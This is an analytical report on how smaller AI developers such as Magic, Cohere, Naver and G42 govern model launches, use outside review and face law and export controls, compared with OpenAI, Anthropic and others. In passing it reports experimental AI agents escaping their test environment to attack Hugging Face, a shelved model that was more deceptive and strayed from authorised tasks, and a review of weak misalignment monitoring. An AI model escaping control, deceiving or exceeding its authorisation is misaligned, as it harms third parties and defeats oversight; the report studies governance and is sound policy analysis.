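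| Naver | The 2024 red-teaming challenge and academic help with the consultation process | Expert advice on evaluations and key decisions |
| Magic | None apparent | Advice on thresholds and tests |

Most of the work in the middle column is help with writing rules and procedures. Of the items in that column, outsiders tested a model only in Naver's challenge, and nobody checked whether a company had followed its framework. Cohere's framework, both versions of Naver's framework, and G42's transparency report contain no example of an outside finding delaying or cancelling a launch.

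This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because companies rarely publicise a product that nearly went wrong and security testers usually work under confidentiality agreements. Cohere describes its penetration tests as routine, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But customers and the public can't give the companies much credit for reviews whose authors and results they can't see. Even a short statement giving the tester's name, the dates, the access provided and the number of serious problems still unresolved would help.

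### The case for light review

The best argument for light review is that less capable models need less of it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models aren't yet among the most advanced, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. The reasoning is similar when G42 compares its models with outside models already judged to be below its thresholds. If experts have found that a stronger model can't help anyone make a weapon, paying them to test a weaker one would probably add little.

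The argument that a weaker model doesn't need testing holds only if the model is weaker in the ways that affect risk. General benchmarks could miss the danger of a model trained specially for biology, and G42 recognises that biological design tools need their own safety measures. A weaker model can also be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that reliably refuses to help. The argument becomes less convincing as a company catches up with the leading models. Magic reports that it has beaten every publicly available open base model at predicting text, and Naver advertises performance comparable to the global leaders. Those claims make it hard for either company to argue that its models are too weak to need testing.

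Cost is a reasonable concern for Magic but much less so for the others. Suppose a thorough outside test costs $200,000, an invented figure. That would be 40% of the $0.5 million training run that Magic described in September 2026, but only 5% of the $4 million run that followed. Magic could limit the expense by paying for a test only when a model passes its coding threshold. Cohere, which is seeking billions in new investment, could easily afford one for every major release.

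Outside review can also expose secrets. A tester might leak the model or a customer's data, and a detailed report on biological capabilities could help people who want to cause harm. But companies already manage similar risks when they hire penetration testers. A reviewer can work on the company's own computers, give the full results to the board and the government, and publish only the conclusions. Secrecy doesn't justify hiding that a model failed a weapons test, though it is a good reason to withhold the test's questions and answers.

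Qualified reviewers are scarce, especially those who understand both AI and biological weapons. Even OpenAI promises outside capability testing only "when available and feasible". Cohere could add that research on catastrophic risks is too immature for such tests to reveal much. But a second opinion is more valuable when the methods are uncertain, because the company's choice of method then has more influence on the result.

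The shortage of specialists also matters much less for audits of records. Ordinary auditors could check now whether Cohere's chief scientist saw the penetration test before approving a launch, or whether Naver's experts gave their advice before or after the decision. The companies could then save the specialists for the models that most need testing.

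## What law, customers and export licences require

A company that chooses its own reviewers can stop using them unless someone outside can punish it for doing so. New laws on advanced AI could provide for such punishment, but their thresholds are high, so their strictest duties probably don't apply to any model that Magic, Naver or G42 has trained so far. They may apply to Cohere in Europe. The American government has more leverage over G42, and customers have more over Cohere, but both use it mainly to protect chips and data.

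### The American state laws

| Law | Threshold for the main duties | Duties on decisions and outside review | Maximum penalty | Likely to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework that describes both | $1 million per violation | None of the four |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | Same, and tell the regulator who owns the company | $1 million, then $3 million | None of the four |
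| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Same | Same, and hire an independent auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million | None of the four |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | More than 10²⁵ operations | Assign responsibility for risks and use independent evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Possibly Cohere |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations, advanced technology and significant risk | Manage risks and report to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Naver, but only for lesser duties |

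Under California's SB 53, a developer is a "frontier developer" if it uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a general-purpose model, including any later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how it makes sure staff follow the rules. The law doesn't specify who should decide or how independent the third parties must be, so a company could probably satisfy it with fairly weak arrangements. But the attorney general can sue a company that breaks the arrangements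 it has published.

SB 53 would fill several gaps at the four companies if it applied to them. Naver would have had to publish a justification within 30 days for removing its instruction not to deploy certain systems. Magic and Cohere would need an anonymous channel for staff who assess or manage serious risks to report concerns, and would have to share those reports with their directors every quarter.

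Earlier drafts of the law were stronger. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version that would have required audits from 2030, and late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million penalty might deter Magic, whose larger training run cost about $4 million, but it is tiny compared with Cohere's valuation.

New York has brought its RAISE Act close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The main differences are in enforcement. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must also disclose certain owners to the department. If the law applied to Magic or Cohere, the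 department could learn how much of each company its founders own.

Illinois goes furthest on outside review. Its auditors must assess whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law and examine the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They would therefore have to check whether the person responsible for safety has real power. The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. G42 has voluntarily promised an annual audit, but without any of these protections.

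Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described three bills in Congress that would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

### How far the four companies are from the thresholds

Being based abroad probably wouldn't exempt Cohere, Naver or G42 from the state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models users in those states can access. It also says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

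Magic's larger training run, at about a million chip-hours, gives a rough idea of the distance. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is an assumption, the run used:

1,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about one-seventieth of the American threshold. Magic doesn't appear to publish its revenue, but with about fifty employees it is very unlikely to earn $500 million a year. Magic could train a model ten times larger and still fall outside all three state laws.

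Magic's efficiency also exposes a weakness in legal thresholds based on operation counts. If Magic repeated its reported fiftyfold reduction in operations at a larger scale, it could match a rival's 10²⁶-operation model with only 2 × 10²⁴. The laws would cover the rival's model but not Magic's, even if the two were equally dangerous. California's legislators anticipated something like this, writing that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and they told a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

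Naver, by contrast, easily passes the revenue test, with revenue of about 10.7 trillion won (more than $7 billion) in 2024. But the larger of the two models it released in December 2025 has only 32 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so Naver would have needed about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Developers typically use tens of trillions at most. Naver could have a larger unreleased model, but probably not one large enough to reach 10²⁶.

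Cohere's annualised revenue reportedly reached about $240 million in 2025, so the company probably does not meet the revenue test. That could change as it grows and merges with Aleph Alpha.

G42 could reach the computing threshold soonest. Times of AI reported that the US Commerce Department has authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. G42 probably wouldn't devote all of them to one training run, because it also supplies computing power to customers. Its revenue isn't public, but the revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so G42 could well meet it.

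### Europe's code of practice

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", which brings duties to test the model and reduce its risks. The European Commission offers a code of practice as one way to comply. Cohere and Aleph Alpha have signed it, but Magic, Naver and G42 are not listed as signatories. These three would still have to comply with the AI Act if they offered a systemic-risk model in Europe. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code.

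The code's safety chapter sets out responsibilities in much more detail than the Seoul commitments do. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks, and for providing assurance that the process works. It must also give the people responsible enough resources and authority. It may continue to develop or release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance.

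Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already proved safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators after an early search. Cohere's framework leaves outside testing optional. Smaller companies can ask the Commission's AI Office for support, and the code allows them simpler ways to comply. The merged Cohere would probably be too big to qualify, since the EU's category of small mid-sized companies stops at 750 employees.

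It is unclear whether the safety chapter applies to Cohere yet. Command A, a model Cohere released in 2025, has 111 billion parameters, so it would cross the European threshold if it were trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. Other developers have used that much, but Cohere doesn't appear to have published its figure. If one of its models crosses the threshold, Cohere will need much more than its bright line, because the code requires signatories to consider biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

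Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. For Cohere, the limit would be €15 million, because that is higher than 3% of its reported revenue, about $7 million. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is probably the closest any of these laws comes to an outside veto. Magic could come under the Commission's authority fairly soon, because another tenfold increase in its training compute would bring the total to roughly 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

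### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea began enforcing its AI Basic Act on 22 January 2026. The strictest safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI, which must meet all three conditions in the table, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the computing standard. The operator of a high-performance system must manage its risks throughout its life and report the results to the science ministry. The law doesn't appear to require independent testing or to require a particular person to make the launch decision.

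Naver is more likely to have duties as a provider of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care. According to Cooley (2026), such providers must have a plan to protect users, a way for humans to intervene, and records of their safety measures. Operators must also try to assess the effects on fundamental rights before launch. These duties concern particular uses of AI, which may help explain why Naver rewrote its framework around services.

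The penalties are very light. A company pays a fine only if it ignores an order to correct a violation, and the maximum is 30 million won, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Naver took in that much revenue about every minute and a half in 2024. The government has also promised a grace period before it starts issuing fines. Naver would probably worry much more about bad publicity from a public order than about the fine.

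### False statements about a voluntary framework

A company below every threshold could still face legal action for misleading people about its safety rules. California is testing this approach against OpenAI, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The suit came after experimental OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment in July and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face.

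SB 53 didn't cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its testing as secure and closely monitored, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. A court has yet to decide whether the allegations are true or whether these laws apply. If California wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to make sure their safety claims are accurate.

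Magic is probably the most legally exposed of the four, because it is based in San Francisco and its policy makes a specific promise. If a model passed the coding threshold before the tests for dangerous capabilities were ready, and Magic continued training while its website still included the words "we will halt", the attorney general could argue that the statement misleads customers and the public. Magic might reply that it intended to stop when it wrote the policy, but that defence would weaken the longer it left the promise online.

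Cohere's statement that its red teaming "may include" outsiders would be hard to prove false, because it allows for exercises without any. Liability for false statements can therefore encourage companies to make vaguer promises. G42's commitment to annual external reviews is easier to check. If G42 kept advertising the reviews without holding any, it could face a claim in any jurisdiction where it does business and the law forbids misleading statements. Shareholders might also sue Naver over a false safety claim that affected its share price.

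SB 53 separately bans both large and smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk. However, its penalty clause names only large developers, and the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. None of these rules requires a developer below the thresholds to keep a promise indefinitely, and such a developer can usually avoid future liability by deleting the promise before breaking it.

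### G42's agreement with Microsoft and its chip licences

G42 has given outsiders more contractual power than the other three companies appear to have given. Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which binds the two companies and which the American and Emirati governments helped shape. It covers security, trade rules and responsible AI. Microsoft's Brad Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments.

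That is a firmer consequence than anything in G42's safety framework. But the companies haven't published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires tests for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft also profits from G42's growth, which gives it a reason not to enforce the agreement too strictly.

The American government has a different kind of leverage over G42, which needs its permission to buy the best chips. The licence depends on G42 meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The chips must operate inside the Regulated Technology Environment, which G42 developed under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments. It includes staff screening, continuous logging, separation between users, and controls on physical and electronic access.

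In February 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a further monitoring scheme (The National, 2026). The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that the scheme would use location verification and cryptographic tracking to show American officials where the chips are and how customers use them. The main aim is to keep China from using the chips. In April, the US State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

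Neither the existing controls nor the new scheme seems designed to detect a dangerous model. If G42 trained a model on authorised chips, in the right building and with properly screened staff, the monitoring might show nothing wrong even if the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

The controls could still help enforce the anti-theft rules in G42's framework. Staff screening and access logs make it harder to steal a model's weights, and G42 could lose its chips as well as its reputation if these measures fail. The logs could also help an auditor find a large training run that G42's staff had failed to register for review.

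Outside reviewers of these controls need to be independent too. Alvarez & Marsal's report on securing exported chips, *Verifying The Stack* (2026), cites G42's framework. The consultancy discloses that its security practice helped design the underlying environment while at another firm. A reviewer without that history would provide better evidence that the controls work.

The United States probably had the most leverage before the first advanced chips arrived in May 2026. It can still refuse later shipments, though it has since moved to ease its chip rules for the Emirates, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. It could use some of its remaining leverage on model safety, for example by making a licence conditional on G42 letting a government institute test, before release, any model trained on the chips with more than 10²⁵ operations.

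### Cohere's security authorisation and customer tests

In May 2026, Cohere obtained FedRAMP High authorization, which lets American federal agencies use its models for sensitive but unclassified work. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services. The High level involves about 425 controls, according to BriefGlance's *Cav Secures FedRAMP High, Unlocking AI Compliance for U.S. Agencies* (2026), an article about another company. They cover, among other things, who can access data, how the service encrypts it and how staff respond to a break-in.

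Cohere got its authorisation through Second Front Systems, whose Game Warden platform already had one. The company's *Cohere Achieves FedRAMP High Authorization Through Second Front* describes this as an inherited framework, meaning Cohere could rely on security controls already in place on the platform. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but it makes the authorisation even less informative about Cohere's models. A model could keep an agency's files secure and still write working malware for an employee who asked.

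The authorisation also has limited relevance to customers who run Cohere's software on their own computers, sometimes with no internet connection. They have to check the security of those installations themselves.

Customers can impose a more direct test by refusing to accept or pay for a system until it meets their requirements. Suppose a bank asks a Cohere model 2,000 questions about its mortgage rules, requires 98% correct answers, and tries to make the model reveal other customers' records. If the model fails, Cohere could lose the contract within weeks, much faster than a regulator could fine it. The bank would probably judge these failures better than Cohere would, because it knows its own rules and data.

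But the bank has little reason to pay to test whether the model can help make a virus, since it would bear little of the harm. Ten banks could test the same model thoroughly and all leave out biology. Their results would normally stay private, so a hospital considering the model wouldn't learn what they had found.

A large customer could also use its contract to strengthen Cohere's internal rules. It could require the chief scientist to sign a statement that the model had passed its final safety evaluation, and require Cohere to notify it within five days if the chief executive overruled the decision. A false statement would be a breach of contract, and the customer could act on it even if Cohere had not reached any legal threshold. Government customers are in the best position to ask for this, because they buy on behalf of the public who would bear the harm.

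## How the largest developers arrange and use the same powers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft mostly haven't settled who makes the final decision, a question the four smaller developers also leave open. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advice of its safety group, Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with one officer, and Google DeepMind is less clear than Cohere about who decides. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have better arrangements for advice and oversight than the smaller developers, and both have publicly delayed a model.

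### Who decides

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and sometimes outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | An "appropriate governance function" | Not named |
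| Microsoft | Staff who recommend deployment | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | The board |

Under **OpenAI**'s April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends the safeguards a model needs. The chief executive or a delegate approves or rejects the recommendation, and can also decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

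On paper, Sam Altman has about as much power over a launch at OpenAI as Aidan Gomez has at Cohere, but Altman would find it harder to use that power quietly. Gomez could take back the chief scientist's authority in a private conversation. At OpenAI, staff write up their test results for the advisory group, so Altman would have to reject a recommendation that several senior people had seen, and the board committee could ask for the documents.

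OpenAI also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold at that stage, even if it has no plans to release the model. Cohere and Naver have no such rule about development.

OpenAI may soon change its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it, though OpenAI still applied the framework's thresholds in September. In May, OpenAI published a second document for complying with Californian and European law, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

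In its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, which is about as loose as Cohere's wording on red teaming.

A good structure also needs people to run it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Without specialists in testing for severe risks, the advisory group would have much weaker evidence for its recommendations.

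Under version 3.4 of **Anthropic**'s *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy as a result. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or who can dismiss the officer.

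The board and the trust must both give their approval in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The extra check is sensible because a company in a race could use this argument to justify almost anything.

Anthropic also has rules for some matters that the four smaller companies leave open. Staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously to more than one person, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to at least one member of the board. G42 hasn't said who receives reports from its hotline. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal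 confidential information. However, a review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information.

Anthropic now promises less than Magic does about stopping development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors, and no strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also says it may pause whenever it thinks best.

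Magic could make the same argument with more force, since a pause at a company of fifty people would hardly slow the industry, but its policy still includes the words "we will halt". Naver and Anthropic both removed a promise in 2026. Anthropic published a long explanation, but Naver didn't explain why it removed its instruction not to deploy certain systems.

**Microsoft** keeps the decision further from the people who build its models. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, staff who recommend a launch must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then decide. Microsoft doesn't name these officers or limit who can be a delegate.

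Microsoft also commits to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, until it can. It looks for early signs of dangerous capabilities during the main training run, after it, after any further training, and again before release. Magic checks its coding threshold only at the end of a run, so Microsoft has a better chance than Magic of stopping in time.

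Version 2.0 of **Google DeepMind**'s framework named three internal councils that might review a model. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", as Stelling and colleagues point out. Unless a later version has restored the names, outsiders know less about who decides at Google DeepMind than at Cohere.

### How the documents score

The same study has the most detailed evidence on whether the four smaller companies' documents are vaguer than the largest developers'. Stelling and colleagues divided their 65 criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, 25% for limited information, 75% for substantial detail and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A statement that the company "may" do something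 scored lower than one that it "will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 was third with 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), and xAI and NVIDIA (16% each). Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) came last. These scores are low, but the researchers measured the frameworks against what they would expect of a mature high-risk industry. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from the other frameworks would have scored only 54%.

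The table compares the four smaller companies with the four large developers discussed above, using scores from the study.

| Criterion | G42 | Naver | Magic | Cohere | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 24% | 10% | 11% | 8% | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |
| Governance | 38% | 18% | 10% | 7% | 49% | 35% | 12% | 25% |
| Executive risk officer | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
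| Committee that advises management | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| People who can challenge management | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Reports to management and the board | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| External audit | 90% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Board oversight | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
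| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Overall, Magic, Naver and Cohere have vaguer documents than the largest developers. The pattern is less consistent on governance, where Naver scores higher than Google DeepMind, and Magic scores only two points lower than Google DeepMind. Even the leaders have large gaps, and OpenAI, like most of the twelve companies, scored zero for having an executive risk officer. It also scored zero for internal audit, as did Magic, Naver and Cohere.

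G42's third place depends on its governance score. Without that score, G42 averages about 20% across the other three areas and falls to fifth, behind Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers who did the scoring were at SaferAI, which had advised G42 on governance while helping to write its framework. A group that advises a company on governance will recommend the provisions it thinks are important, and may then reward them when it scores the result. A score from a group that had no part in writing the framework would be more convincing.

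The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it would work. Naver got 90% for how often it evaluates its models, even though its three-month schedule may not have covered its own language model. Cohere got 25% for an executive risk officer because its chief executive delegates authority to the chief scientist, who probably also helps build the models.

A score also can't show whether a company keeps its commitments. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised. A company could also have careful internal procedures but publish very little about them, which may be true of Google DeepMind. The researchers argue that a low score is still a fair criticism in that case, because outsiders can't rely on procedures they don't know about.

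Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas this study put Meta slightly ahead. The results differ mainly because other assessments also consider things like safety research, while this study looked only at the frameworks.

Some of the scores are also out of date. They are based on Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite and on Naver's 2024 framework. Both companies would probably now lose marks for their rules on halting, although Anthropic might gain some for its new provisions on outside review.

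On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered most advanced (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Larger developers could perhaps learn from these companies, but the researchers also suggest that a company with less capable models can make ambitious promises more easily because it faces less pressure to carry them out. That may partly explain why Magic and G42 have kept firm rules on halting development while Anthropic dropped its own, which it was more likely to have to follow soon.

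### Models that OpenAI and Anthropic have held back

In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

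OpenAI's framework therefore required stronger safeguards, including new monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. This is good evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders had to take most of this on trust.

The thresholds also didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July. It came from agents still in testing, so the power to withhold a release would have made no difference.

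OpenAI then shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was reportedly more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

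Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, explained the decision publicly, but the framework gave the final decision to Altman or a delegate, so Jain's role was probably to advise. Outsiders could see that the model wasn't released, but they would need the test results to tell whether OpenAI had applied a strict standard or the model was too unreliable to sell. Customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons not to release the model.

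The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* said stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. Shelving a model is much easier when its replacement is only weeks away. A company like Magic, with one large model in development at a time, would give up much more by shelving it.

Outsiders may be able to verify more next time. On 16 November, OpenAI announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on talking to employees, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the results. The programme is only a pilot and began seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so the assessors probably had no part in that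 decision. It still goes well beyond anything Magic, Cohere, Naver or G42 has promised.

Anthropic went further and put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. The delay seems to have been voluntary, because Anthropic commits in its policy to a delay only in a few situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

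Anthropic delayed a training run nine months after removing its general promise to pause, which suggests that a company's written rules are a poor guide to what it will do. The decision also supports part of the case for a powerful founder, since Amodei co-founded the company and could act without waiting for a threshold. But a chief executive with that freedom could also decide against a delay, and competitors and the public can't plan around a voluntary decision.

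Outsiders would find this delay very hard to verify. They can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether it has started training one, and they can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway. The benefits may also be small, because smaller-scale research continues. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks of security work could still be very valuable if it prevents theft of the model.

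### METR's review of Anthropic

The best example of outside scrutiny at a large developer is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was published on 20 October and was unrelated to a launch. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions.

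METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do much damage. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious problem because models are quickly becoming more capable.

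METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside reviewers of G42 or Cohere could easily form too favourable a view in the same way, because they have little to rely on except what the company chooses to publish.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on its risk reports. METR could disagree publicly, but it had no power to overrule them or stop a model. Anthropic decided to delay training about six weeks after METR's review. The review may have contributed to that decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

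METR also helped G42 write its framework and is one of the four organisations now working inside OpenAI. Very few groups can do this work, so companies that want a reviewer with no ties to the industry may struggle to find one.

### The silence from the four smaller companies

No similar delay at Magic, Cohere, Naver or G42 has become widely known. They may never have had a model dangerous enough to withhold, so this doesn't show that they would ignore their own rules. They also get much less press coverage, and a delay at Cohere might look like an ordinary change of schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, benefit from announcing a delay because it makes them look responsible and technologically ahead.

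The lack of a publicly known case in which a small developer held back a dangerous model is only weak evidence that it wouldn't do so. As a rough example, if there is a 10% chance that the developer has ever had to make that choice and a 30% chance that the public would have heard about the delay, even a developer that would hold the model back has only a 3% chance (0.1 × 0.3) of having a publicly known case. Someone who initially put the chance that it would hold the model back at 50% should therefore lower that estimate to about 49% after hearing of no such case.

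The result would be very different for a company like OpenAI. If there were a 90% chance that it had faced the choice and an 80% chance that the public would hear about it, a company that would act responsibly would have a 72% chance of a known case. Hearing of no such case would then lower your estimate that the company would act responsibly from 50% to about 22%.

The lack of reported delays is not reassuring either. A company would also have none to report if it had never tested its models properly, or if it had found a problem and launched anyway. G42 could make its record much more informative by stating in its annual transparency report how many models its committees had reviewed, delayed and rejected. Cohere could publish the same figures for its chief scientist's decisions without revealing anything about its customers.
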